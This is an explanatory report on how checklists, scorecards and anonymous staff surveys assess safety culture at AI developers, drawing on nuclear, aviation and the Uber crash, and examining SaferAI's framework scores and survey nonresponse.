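# Checklists and questionnaires for assessing safety culture at AI developers

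## What safety culture is and how it can be assessed

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as a launch date or a budget. The nuclear industry and aviation have tried to assess it for decades. More recently, regulators, campaigners, researchers and some AI developers have begun to ask about safety culture at the companies that build and train AI models. Many of them use tools that require few resources, either a checklist that an outsider applies to a company's published documents or a questionnaire that the company or its staff fill in.

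*Safety climate* is what staff say about safety at one point in time, which is the part of safety culture that a survey can measure. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer publishes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set limits. A few people can write a good safety framework without changing how the rest of the company works.

Suppose a restaurant has an excellent hygiene plan. Staff must check the fridge temperature every two hours, log it, and throw the food away if the fridge has been too warm. On a busy Friday nobody checks. At closing time the cook records every reading for the evening as 4 °C, because the owner shouted at the last person who threw out a tray of chicken. An inspector who reads the plan and the log will find nothing wrong. The restaurant has a good framework but a poor culture, and the difference between what is on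 paper and what people do is called a *policy-practice gap*.

*Safety Culture*, an entry on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, repeats a shorter definition of safety culture as how an organisation behaves "when no one is watching". According to the entry, managers typically respond to the idea by asking why they need it when they already have a safety management system (a formal set of safety rules and responsibilities).

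### From Chernobyl to AI companies

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it, without defining it, in a report on the Chernobyl nuclear power plant accident. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". This covers both the arrangements that managers make and the way staff respond to them. The group added that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

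The group at first put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators. In 1992 it revised this account and found that safety culture was deficient at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear power (quoted in *Much ado about safety culture*, 2006). A questionnaire given only to control-room staff would have missed most of these deficiencies.

The group also predicted in 1991 that everyone in the industry would insist they already did this. So it added several pages of questions about tangible signs of safety culture, and warned that the questions were an aid to self-examination and not a Yes/No checklist.

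An early official finding about an AI developer's safety culture came after a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The NTSB listed the operator's distraction first among the causes, followed by failures of risk assessment and oversight at Uber's unit. It traced all those failures to an "inadequate safety culture".

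The full NTSB report describes the evidence about safety culture at Uber's unit. The unit banned phone use at the wheel and had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Phone use while driving was a firing offence under the unit's policy, yet nine of the 18 operators caught breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 got remedial training and kept their jobs, though some of their breaches may have been less serious. The unit's drug policy required a test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one. The investigators did not think impairment played any part in the crash and cited the missing test only as evidence of culture. Besides failing to follow its own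 policies, the unit had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

Researchers were applying the idea to AI at about the same time. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) listed five strategies for building a safety culture, including hiring and training for safety, and extensive reporting of failures and near misses. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) called for a strong safety culture in organisations responsible for AI systems and cited Boeing as a warning, because it had a poor safety culture in an industry known for a good one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) stressed that rules and procedures are not enough unless members of the organisation internalise them.

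*Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (Manheim, 2023) argues that audits and standards help people who care about safety but turn into box-ticking where people do not, as with carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. Manheim doubts that the approach of older industries will transfer easily to AI. Those industries built their safety cultures around routines, such as checklists and exercises, that deal with present dangers. Most AI risks, in his account, are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people, and the field does not agree on what they are. He adds that AI companies took their norms from academia and start-ups, which had little practice in thinking about accidents.

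This makes it hard to reuse a nuclear questionnaire, because a question about whether colleagues "take the risks seriously" assumes that they all have the same risks in mind. Manheim probably overstates the difference between AI developers and older industries, though, when he says that everything stops for a safety problem at airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, as Boeing and Chernobyl suggest.

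### Four questions and five kinds of evidence

An assessor may want to know any of four things about a company's safety policies. They tend to get harder to find out as the list goes on, and the IAEA questions of 1991 include examples of each:

- **Does a policy exist?** Has the operator issued a statement of safety policy?
- **What is in it?** Does the statement put nuclear safety above other demands?
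- **Do people follow it?** Do staff keep to procedures when a quicker method is available? How often do production needs interrupt scheduled training?
- **Does it work?** Can managers name changes that came out of safety reviews?

A company can have a sensible policy and follow it without becoming any safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how this happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran an internal stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bond portfolio. In response, the department changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. If an assessor had asked whether the bank ran stress tests, it could truthfully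 have answered yes.

Five kinds of evidence bear on the four questions, and each has its usual instrument.

| Evidence | How an assessor collects it | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Document checklist: an outside scorer applies fixed criteria to a company's published texts | Whether a policy exists and what is in it | The company chose what to publish |
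| Official company answers | Company questionnaire: the company answers fixed questions about itself | The same, plus policies that are not public; the company's own word on whether people follow them | The company has a stake in the result |
| Staff answers | Staff survey: employees answer fixed questions individually, usually anonymously | Whether staff believe that people follow the policy | Staff know their own corner best, and some will fear exposure |
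| Interviews | Conversations with room for follow-up questions | Whether people follow the policy, and why not; some evidence on whether it works | Small numbers, and much depends on who picks the interviewees |
| Observation | Outsiders watch work and inspect records | Whether people follow the policy and, given time, whether it changes decisions | Expensive, needs the company's consent, and people behave better in company |

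Older industries seldom rely on only one of the methods in this table. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, which covers the related problem of protecting nuclear sites, combines surveys, interviews, document review and observation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), in discussing how auditors might treat AI developers, notes that the IAEA assesses safety culture on site. Nuclear operators also use peer review, in which experienced people from similar organisations make a structured visit.

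It is hard to tell whether a policy works even by observing its results, because severe accidents are rare and a year without one may be luck. According to Kroll and colleagues, the absence of disaster proves very little about risk control, although a disaster proves that it failed. SKYbrary describes the same problem in aviation, where accidents are so uncommon that almost every organisation assumes it is safe, and where a low number of incident reports can mean that people are afraid to file them. Assessors therefore rely on partial signs, such as whether a safety review ever changed a decision.

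### Validity and reliability

An instrument is *valid* if it measures what its makers say it measures, and *reliable* if it gives the same result when another scorer uses it or when someone repeats it and nothing has changed in between.

A restaurant inspector who grades hygiene by counting the pages of the hygiene plan has a very reliable measure, since any colleague will count the same number. The measure is not valid, because a restaurant with a long plan can still fail to keep its chicken cold. If two inspectors instead spend an evening in the kitchen and each rate the owner's "commitment to hygiene" out of ten, they are at least looking at the right thing. But if one writes 8 and the other 4, the rating is unreliable, and the owner can fairly ask what it means.

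*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores safety frameworks on a long list of indicators, which are items on which a company receives a score or grade. One indicator is "The company has a strong risk culture". One company got 75% on it, and the stated reason was that its framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. This suggests that someone at the company thought the practices worth writing down, but it is weak evidence of how its engineers work. The 75% may be a fair grade for the text, but reading the text isn't enough to establish whether the company has a strong risk culture.

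People who run assessments also confuse reliability with validity. SKYbrary advises anyone who doubts the validity of a safety culture survey to run two independent surveys in parallel, and adds that past attempts produced comparable results. Agreement between two surveys supports their reliability, but if staff are afraid to answer honestly, both will give the same wrong results.

Making scorers agree can conflict with measuring safety culture itself. The easiest way to get agreement is to narrow each question to something countable, and in a company the countable things are mostly documents, committees and training hours.

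### If culture cannot be installed

Kroll and colleagues, who work at three US universities and Google's research arm, published an article in July 2026 that bears on what an instrument can measure. They criticise engineers for treating culture like an operating system that a company can install, a comparison they take from the scholar Susan Silbey. In their view, culture is a background of norms, meanings and power relations, with its own history, that shapes which actions staff see as open to them. It can allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

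A company can appoint an official sceptic to its launch meetings, but experiments cited by Kroll and colleagues found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. Real dissent can also fail, as it did before the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold and the launch went ahead under pressure at NASA and its contractor. Both cases would have fully met an indicator such as "staff can raise objections before a launch", even though the dissent had little or no effect. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about documentation, which helps when teams use it to work out problems but may otherwise amount to what the scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals".

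A safety culture score that counts a committee, a hotline and a training course may only measure things that a company can buy to raise its score. Kroll and colleagues think that checklists are good for identifying risks and communicating them, but that people in computing misuse them as pass/fail standards. The IAEA group was more hopeful in 1991. It held that attitudes, though intangible, naturally lead to tangible signs, so an assessor can infer the attitudes from the signs. But a company can produce many of the signs without having the attitudes.

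An assessor can reasonably prefer signs that the company has given something up for safety, such as a release delayed by a safety finding. The IAEA list includes a question of this kind, about whether attitude to safety has decided anyone's promotion to management. Kroll and colleagues give another example from large internet companies, which agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate and hold back new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can usually override the limit, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a review afterwards, which an assessor can ask to see.

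The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look for conflicts between an organisation's stated values and its actual behaviour, and then to find out what drives the behaviour. On this view, an assessment of culture starts with the gap between policy and practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) moves towards this approach when it tells auditors to check whether a company's culture involves actively looking for hidden faults, as well as whether policies exist. But it also borrows a scale of cultures, from "pathological" ones marked by blame and denial up to "generative" ones, which encourages auditors to give scores.

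Kroll and colleagues do not offer a measure, and they call the validation of governance practices an open research problem. Much of their evidence comes from disasters where somebody had already established that the organisation failed. These cases show that an organisation can have good paperwork and still have a disaster. Whether companies with better scores have fewer accidents on average remains an empirical question.

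### Who uses the results

Regulators have the most obvious use for these assessments. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that developers of high-risk AI could be required to provide evidence of their safety culture, or to score high enough in an independent assessment, as part of showing that they are safe. The Uber case involved a weaker arrangement, in which US road-safety officials invited developers of self-driving cars to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 developers had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone, and the officials had published no evaluation of the submissions. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments compulsory and evaluating them.

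The public mostly sees these assessments as grades, such as those in the AI Safety Index, a published scorecard of AI companies. Manheim thinks audits work best where a company already cares, but also sees some promise in them for making a lack of safety common knowledge. Investors have money at stake. Boeing's 737 MAX fleet was grounded for well over a year after two fatal crashes, and Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders had reason to want to know about that stress test. Staff use such judgements when they choose an employer. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can choose where they work, and do move based on how serious a firm seems about safety.

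Companies also arrange their own assessments. After the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit commissioned an outside review. Largely because of the review's recommendations, the unit set up an independent safety department and hired people with more than 20 years of experience in safety management to lead it.

Regulators, companies, journalists and campaign groups need different things from an instrument. A regulator who might withhold a licence over a low score needs a highly reliable instrument, because the company will contest the result. A company looking for its own weak spots can use a less reliable one as long as people answer honestly, which they are less likely to do if a licence depends on their answers. These users also have access to different information. A company can question its own staff and a regulator may have the power to demand records, but a journalist or campaign group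 usually has only what the company has chosen to publish, which for an AI developer is mainly its safety framework.

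## Scoring published safety frameworks against a checklist

Outside scorers usually apply document checklists to AI developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the French nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, is an unusually detailed example. The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and explained every score, so readers can trace each one back to the sentence it is based on.

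### From criteria to a total

Scorers first have to decide what to read. For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI read everything the companies had made public, including research papers and model cards (documents released with a model that describe how the company tested it). For the later study, the researchers read only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish more, which could raise their scores, and model cards vary too much to compare.

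Scoring only published frameworks can miss safety work that a developer actually does. In 2022, Anthropic described having testers probe its models for any harm they could find, instead of checking for known risks. Its framework doesn't commit to this and scored 0% for looking for unknown risks.

The twelve companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All of them published a framework, as they had promised in connection with a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, made the same promise but did not publish one. Because those six have no framework to score, they look better in a ranking than companies with low scores.

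**Choosing criteria.** The 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They fall into four groups:

- identifying risks
- analysing and evaluating them, which includes saying how much risk is too much
- treating them, through security and other safeguards
- governance, which covers who decides, who checks and how the company handles dissent

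SaferAI calls this benchmark aspirational, so a score of 30% does not mean that a company meets 30% of current expectations.

Each criterion has a heading and a short list of things to look for. For example, under "The company has a strong risk culture", the scorer looks for a commitment to build such a culture, or for parts of one, such as risk training and safety drills.

Each of the four groups counts for 25% of the total score. Within governance, decision-making counts for 25%; advice and challenge, audit, and oversight count for 20% each; culture counts for 10%; and transparency counts for 5%. Culture is therefore worth 2.5% of the total. The researchers set the weights using their own judgement of what matters for managing risk. Someone who thinks culture decides whether a developer keeps its other commitments when it is busy would give it far more weight.

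The study scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, making 780 pairs of company and criterion. For each pair, it gives any relevant quotations, a score, the reasoning and usually a suggestion for improvement. The scoring took a lot of work, with more than 100 pages of frameworks to read and more than 100,000 words of explanations.

**Scoring each one.** The scale has seven steps:

| Score | Meaning |
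|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, in substantial detail |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Firm language earns more than hedged language, so "we will" beats "we may consider".

The full definitions also include implementation. A score of 50%, for instance, calls for evidence of "partial implementation", although the scorers have only a text to assess. This can mislead people who read about the scores later. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on the ratings SaferAI released that July, explained 100% to mean that a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion. A reader would naturally take that as a finding about what companies do.

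One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This catches slips, but reviewers who start from a colleague's score and reasoning are likely to drift towards them. A better test of reliability is to have two people score the same frameworks without seeing each other's marks, then publish how often they agreed. Anyone building a checklist could do this on a sample of 50 pairs in a few days.

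The total is a weighted average of weighted averages, and the sums are worth checking. On three criteria about risk indicators, weighted 45%, 45% and 10%, xAI scored 25%, 10% and 0%. The weighted average is about 16%, but the results table gives 21%. The researchers used special rules for some criteria, which may explain the difference. It changes xAI's total by about a quarter of a point.

### What the twelve companies scored

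Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, then G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. xAI scored 16%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and adding those up with the usual weights. The result was 54%, three times the median. They conclude that companies could do much better by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

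The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. SaferAI suggests this is because risk committees and internal auditors have a long history in banking and aviation, so AI companies could adopt them now, whereas nobody yet has good methods for measuring some AI risks. That is plausible, but governance may also be the easiest part of a framework to write. The 54% is the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best passages from different companies, and a company could get most of the way to that score by copying those passages.

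The study partly supports this less flattering reading. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capabilities. They suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious documents easier to publish. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Even if the marking was perfectly fair, a company that gets help from people who think about frameworks in the same way as the scorers would probably do well.

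Other assessors have reached different rankings. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit commitments, since Meta's framework is more definite about modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording that leaves room for discretion. Both rankings may be accurate because they measure different things, but only one can be the right guide to which company to trust.

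*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes what the frameworks share and where they differ without scoring them. It notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise domain-specific risks and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere scored 8% partly because it wrote a different kind of document.

Such scores also go out of date. The 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally. The revised study mentions version 3 but doesn't score it.

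### How xAI scored 58% for culture

xAI had the second-highest culture score of the twelve, behind Anthropic's 63%. The study lists a "relatively strong overall safety culture" among its highlights. The score is the average of three criteria, each worth a third of culture and so about 0.83% of the total.

| Criterion | xAI's score | Points added to xAI's total | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
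| Tone from the top | 50% | 0.42 | Statements that xAI "seriously considers safety and security" and that advanced AI could help people build weapons |
| Risk culture | 50% | 0.42 | A line about surveying employees on the future of AI |
| Speak-up culture | 75% | 0.63 | Two sentences on anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection |
| **Culture overall** | **58%** | **1.46** | |

The 50% for risk culture is hard to defend, even though the scorer noted that a higher mark would require training and other measures. The passage says that xAI will "survey employees for their views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability. Such a survey would show how fast staff expect AI to advance, but not whether they feel able to delay a launch. The survey is also listed among information that xAI says it "may publish", so it is unclear whether xAI has promised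 to run one.

The speak-up score has better support. xAI says it will let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It also says they have whistleblower protections if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The scorer found that this lacked detail. Anthropic got 90% for a more detailed policy, under which staff can take complaints about the official who runs the framework to board members, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

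The study quotes xAI's sentence on anonymous reporting twice, with slightly different wording and different page numbers. The culture entry still seems to be based on an older version of the framework, although the promise hardly changed between versions.

Now suppose that xAI added one sentence committing all technical staff to yearly risk training and regular safety drills, and that the scorer raised its risk culture from 50% to 75%. NVIDIA has 75% for a passage of roughly this kind. The effect on the total is:

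25 points × 1/3 (share of culture) × 10% (share of governance) × 25% (share of total) ≈ 0.2 points

xAI's culture score would rise from 58% to 67% and its governance score from 15.8% to 16.6%. Its total would rise by a fifth of a point, which would probably vanish in rounding. Deleting the survey line would have a larger effect. If risk culture fell to 0%, which is what Meta and Amazon have, culture would drop to 42% and the total by 0.4 points. A company that has written nothing on a subject gains the most. Google DeepMind scored 0% for speak-up culture, and two sentences like xAI's would take its culture score from 12% to 37% and add 0.6 points to its total.

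A single sentence or a scorer's mood can therefore change the culture score a lot while barely affecting the total. A stricter scorer who went one step lower on each of xAI's three culture criteria would have given it 33% for culture instead of 58%. Errors like that tend to cancel out over 65 criteria but are unlikely to over three. A reader who cares about culture is better off reading the quoted passages than relying on the score.

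At the top of the table, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point. Its culture score is 43 points higher, which at a weight of 2.5% also comes to about one point. Nearly all of Anthropic's lead could therefore come from what the two companies wrote about culture in their frameworks.

Culture also raises xAI's governance score. It has a tenth of the weight but accounts for more than a third of xAI's marks in that group, because the framework mentions no risk committee, executive risk officer or board oversight of risk. xAI scored 5% on treating risks, the lowest of the twelve.

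### Grades without a total

An additive score lets a framework make up for missing security measures with positive statements about culture. An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), tried to avoid this by suggesting that each framework be graded from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. Only four companies had published a framework at the time.

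The seven criteria fall into three categories, which assess whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can verify either of those things. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got As on everything else. They expected readers to average the grades anyway, so they suggested a formula that multiplies the three category scores together, each with its own weight. As written, the weights would not affect the ranking, because multiplying every company's score by the same constants leaves the order unchanged. They would have to be exponents to matter. Multiplying the category scores can still change the ranking, because a company that scores zero in one category scores zero overall. A mild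 version of the idea, the geometric mean of SaferAI's four group scores, would lower xAI from 16% to about 14% and put it behind NVIDIA, with which it is now tied.

The more important difference lies in the second question. Several of the indicators under it are about the company itself:

- Do the people who carry out the framework have enough autonomy, including protection from interference by product teams?
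- Do their incentives favour compliance?
- Does the company give the work enough time, money and talent?

These come much closer to safety culture than a search for the words "risk-aware", but they are very hard to answer from a published text. Alaga and colleagues propose three ways of grading: a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts; a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades; and an audit, in which graders see confidential material and can interview key staff. They single out audits as particularly useful for judging whether a company can and will comply. Experts who have only the document would mostly be guessing about this, and averaging 20 guesses would make the grade more stable but no better informed.

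The paper that introduces the rubric acknowledges that the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that few people have the expertise to apply them, and that graders may struggle to distinguish neighbouring grades. The rubric also contains no sample commitments, so a company that gets a D learns what to improve but not how. SaferAI's 65 narrower criteria address much of this because they are easier to score consistently and come with specific suggestions. However, they check whether the document names a committee rather than whether staff have autonomy.

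### An index that only claims to measure disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the problem by making narrower claims. It scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 indicators of what the companies make public. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

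A few of the transparency index's indicators overlap with SaferAI's governance criteria. One is whether an internal or external body reviews core issues before a model's release. Another is whether the developer discloses a whistleblower protection policy. Meeting the second indicator shows that a policy is public, but not whether staff dare to use it. SaferAI files much the same kind of evidence under "strong speak-up culture". The transparency index's label describes the evidence more accurately, though readers learn less from it about what they want to know.

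Wan and colleagues also collect evidence differently, inviting companies to report on their own practices and gathering the information themselves when a company does not. They gathered it themselves for six of the 13 companies, using AI agents to help search and people to review what the agents found. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the process scored considerably higher, and the researchers acknowledge that scores depend a good deal on a company's effort. This is mostly harmless in an index of disclosure, because the effort produces more public information, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of culture, since a company with a large policy team could outscore one with better habits.

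Comparisons over time are harder. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Some of the fall may come from harder questions, because the researchers rewrote the list of indicators for 2025, but some of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, and in 2025 it no longer did. An assessor who wants to show a trend should keep a core of unchanged indicators and report the scores on them separately.

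### Does the score only reward good writing?

A common objection to document checklists is that they reward wording, so a company with careful engineers but a thin document scores badly. SaferAI accepts this and adds that its criteria test whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could earn marks for an external audit even if the auditor isn't independent. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which borrows some of SaferAI's indicators, the reviewers also stressed the gap between published frameworks and actual practice.

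A written commitment lets outsiders later say that a company broke it. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, critics could point to its promise to share test results. Without that promise, they could only have said that they would have liked a model card. The law is starting to hold companies to their written commitments too. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A checklist that marks down "may" and "as appropriate" gives them a reason to be specific, which is probably its most useful effect.

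This reply only covers promises that a company could be caught breaking. xAI's sentence on anonymous reporting is one, because an employee who suffered retaliation could quote it. The phrase "seriously considers safety and security" is not, and neither is the mention of a survey in a list of things that xAI may publish. Two of the three scores behind xAI's 58% therefore rest on wording that xAI could not be shown to have broken. Anyone applying a checklist can add a column recording what would count as breaking each commitment, and give little or no credit to passages that could not be broken.

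A commitment specific enough to be broken is useful only if someone can tell when it has been. Anyone can see online that a model card is missing, but if a company ignores its reporting channel, or quietly moves someone who used it to a worse job, outsiders will know only if an insider tells them. Most commitments about culture are similarly hard to check from outside, so the defence of document checklists is weakest for the culture part of the score.

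## Anonymous surveys of staff

An anonymous survey is a cheap way to measure safety climate, and it can reach thousands of people in a month, far more than a team of interviewers could. It is also a way to ask staff about things they may well have noticed, such as the company quietly moving a colleague to a worse job after they used its reporting channel. However, some people do not answer, and others are afraid to answer honestly.

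### How Eurocontrol surveys air traffic staff

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, developed its survey after a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. It spent two years adapting and testing methods from the nuclear industry. Kirwan, Reader and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Curve*, explain how the survey works and what happened when an EU-funded project tried it on airlines, aircraft makers and an airport. Their account is favourable, since they work for Eurocontrol and other organisations that ran or hosted the surveys.

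The questionnaire consists of about 55 statements, and respondents mark each one on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It has four parts:

- an anonymous demographic section, which establishes the person's main role (controller, manager, security officer and so on)
- general statements that anyone can answer
- statements for people in operations, such as controllers and maintenance engineers
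- a space for free text

The statements cover up to 11 *dimensions*, which are aspects of safety culture such as management commitment, risk handling, fatigue and speaking up. One dimension is "just culture and reporting". A just culture does not punish people for honest mistakes. With 55 statements and 11 dimensions, each dimension gets about five statements, which limits the effect of one badly worded statement.

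An AI developer could keep most of these dimensions but would need new statements. The ones below are invented.

| Dimension | Possible statement for an AI developer's staff |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | My manager would support delaying a release because of a safety finding. |
| Just culture and reporting | If I reported my own mistake in a safety test, my manager would treat me fairly. |
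| Speaking up | I could tell a senior researcher that I think a model is not safe to release. |
| Staff and equipment | My team has enough time and computing power to finish its safety tests. |
| Communication and learning | I hear what the company changed after a safety incident. |
| Procedures and training | When a deadline is close, people here skip steps in the safety process. |

Agreement is a good sign on every statement except the last, where it is a bad sign. This mix helps the analyst spot people who tick "strongly agree" for every one. The statements describe events that staff could have seen, because a statement like "Safety is a priority here" would mostly test whether staff remember the company's slogans.

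A survey should ask separately whether people feel able to raise a concern and whether they think the company would act on it, because the answers can differ. *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), from the National Guardian's Office, which promotes speaking up in England's health service, reports that about 71.5% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8% believed that their organisation would act on concerns about patient safety.

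Eurocontrol's team secures senior managers' support before the survey starts. Responses then arrive over about a month, typically half of them in the first week. They go directly to an outside analyst, usually a university such as the London School of Economics, and neither Eurocontrol nor the employer sees the raw data. The analyst produces a statistical report and a "spider diagram", a chart with one spoke for each dimension.

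Groups of people with similar jobs then discuss the results in workshops, which some air traffic organisations consider the most valuable part. At the airline easyJet, the survey results pointed to fatigue, and workshop participants connected it to how flexibly the company scheduled its crews. At London Luton Airport, only one of six organisations got workshops, and some of the others had trouble understanding why they had scored as they did. An average can hide the reason, because a team split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement gets the same middling score as one where nobody has an opinion.

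The whole process takes six months to a year, which is slow for an AI developer that may release several models in that time. The questionnaire also fit the two aircraft makers, Airbus and Boeing, less well than the airlines, because it is designed for day-to-day operations. AI developers probably have more in common with aircraft designers than with air traffic controllers, so they would likely need to tailor it heavily.

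Reporting results by group can reveal more than the overall score. In a survey of 7,239 European pilots, those on insecure contracts generally scored lower on safety culture than those on permanent ones. An AI developer could likewise compare contractors with permanent staff, or model testers with sales staff. Airbus surveyed only its design arm, about 2,000 of its 70,000 employees, and Kirwan and colleagues caution that the good results there may not hold for the rest of the company. Similarly, if a developer surveys only its safety researchers, the results may not hold for its other staff.

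### When 600 of 3,000 people answer

An AI developer with 3,000 staff might survey them and get 600 responses, with 510 respondents (85%) saying they feel able to raise safety concerns. The company might then announce that 85% of its staff feel able to speak up.

The other 2,400 staff did not respond. If none of them feels able to speak up, the true share is 510 out of 3,000, or 17%. If all of them do, it is 2,910 out of 3,000, or 97%. Based on the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere in that range.

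The gap between these extremes equals the share of staff who did not answer, here 80 percentage points. If 2,400 people had answered and 85% of them had felt able to speak up, the range would have been 68% to 88%. The margin of error that pollsters quote covers only chance variation in a random sample, not the uncertainty from missing answers. If the company had picked 600 people at random and all of them had answered, the margin would have been less than three points either way. A company that quotes such a margin for 600 volunteers makes its result look far more precise than it is.

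The extremes are unlikely, but it is hard to tell even the direction of the error. Frightened staff may ignore the survey, which would make the company look better than it is, while angry staff may be the first to fill it in, which would make it look worse. Others are tired of surveys, which Kirwan and colleagues suspect partly explains the low participation at Airbus.

An assessor can narrow the range by going after a random sample of those who did not answer. Suppose the outside analyst picks 100 of the 2,400 and persuades all of them to reply, and 60 feel able to speak up. The best estimate for the whole company is then:

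20% × 85% + 80% × 60% = 65%

The margin of error is about eight points either way, so a hundred extra answers narrow the range from 80 points to about 16. In practice, some of the hundred people will still refuse, and the range will be wider. The analyst also needs to know who has not replied, which means keeping a list of names separate from the answers, and staff have to trust that nobody will match the two.

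Two easier checks give weaker evidence about whether respondents represent the whole staff. The analyst can compare early answers with late ones, which assumes that people who needed three reminders resemble those who never answered. The analyst can also compare the respondents' roles with those of all staff. If safety testers are 10% of staff but 3% of respondents, the analyst should report the difference.

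All of these calculations assume that the answers were honest. If some of the 510 ticked "agree" because they thought their manager might find out how they answered, the true share could be below 17%.

### The problem of small teams

A company-wide survey score can hide a serious problem in a small team. In an AI company, a few dozen people may run the tests used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Suppose 30 of 3,000 staff do this work and only six of them feel able to raise concerns, compared with 86% of everyone else. Even if every employee answers, the overall figure is about 85%, less than one point below what it would be if all 30 testers felt able to speak up.

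Reporting the testers' answers separately would show the problem, but it would also show their manager that 24 of the 30 are unhappy. The smaller the group, the easier it is to guess who said what, and if the group is unanimous, the manager knows everyone's answer. Survey analysts therefore often set a minimum, such as ten answers, below which they do not report a group's results. If only a fifth of the 30 testers respond, their six answers would fall below that minimum and would not be reported separately.

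A minimum group size for published results doesn't protect people if readers can subtract one group's results from another's. For example, if the published results show that 30 of the 40 people in a safety department feel able to speak up, and 29 of the 33 in one part of it, anyone can work out that only one of the remaining seven does, and their manager knows who the seven are. Demographic questions create a similar risk, because there may be only one person in the London office who has worked on security for more than five years. Eurocontrol's demographic section sensibly concentrates on a person's main role.

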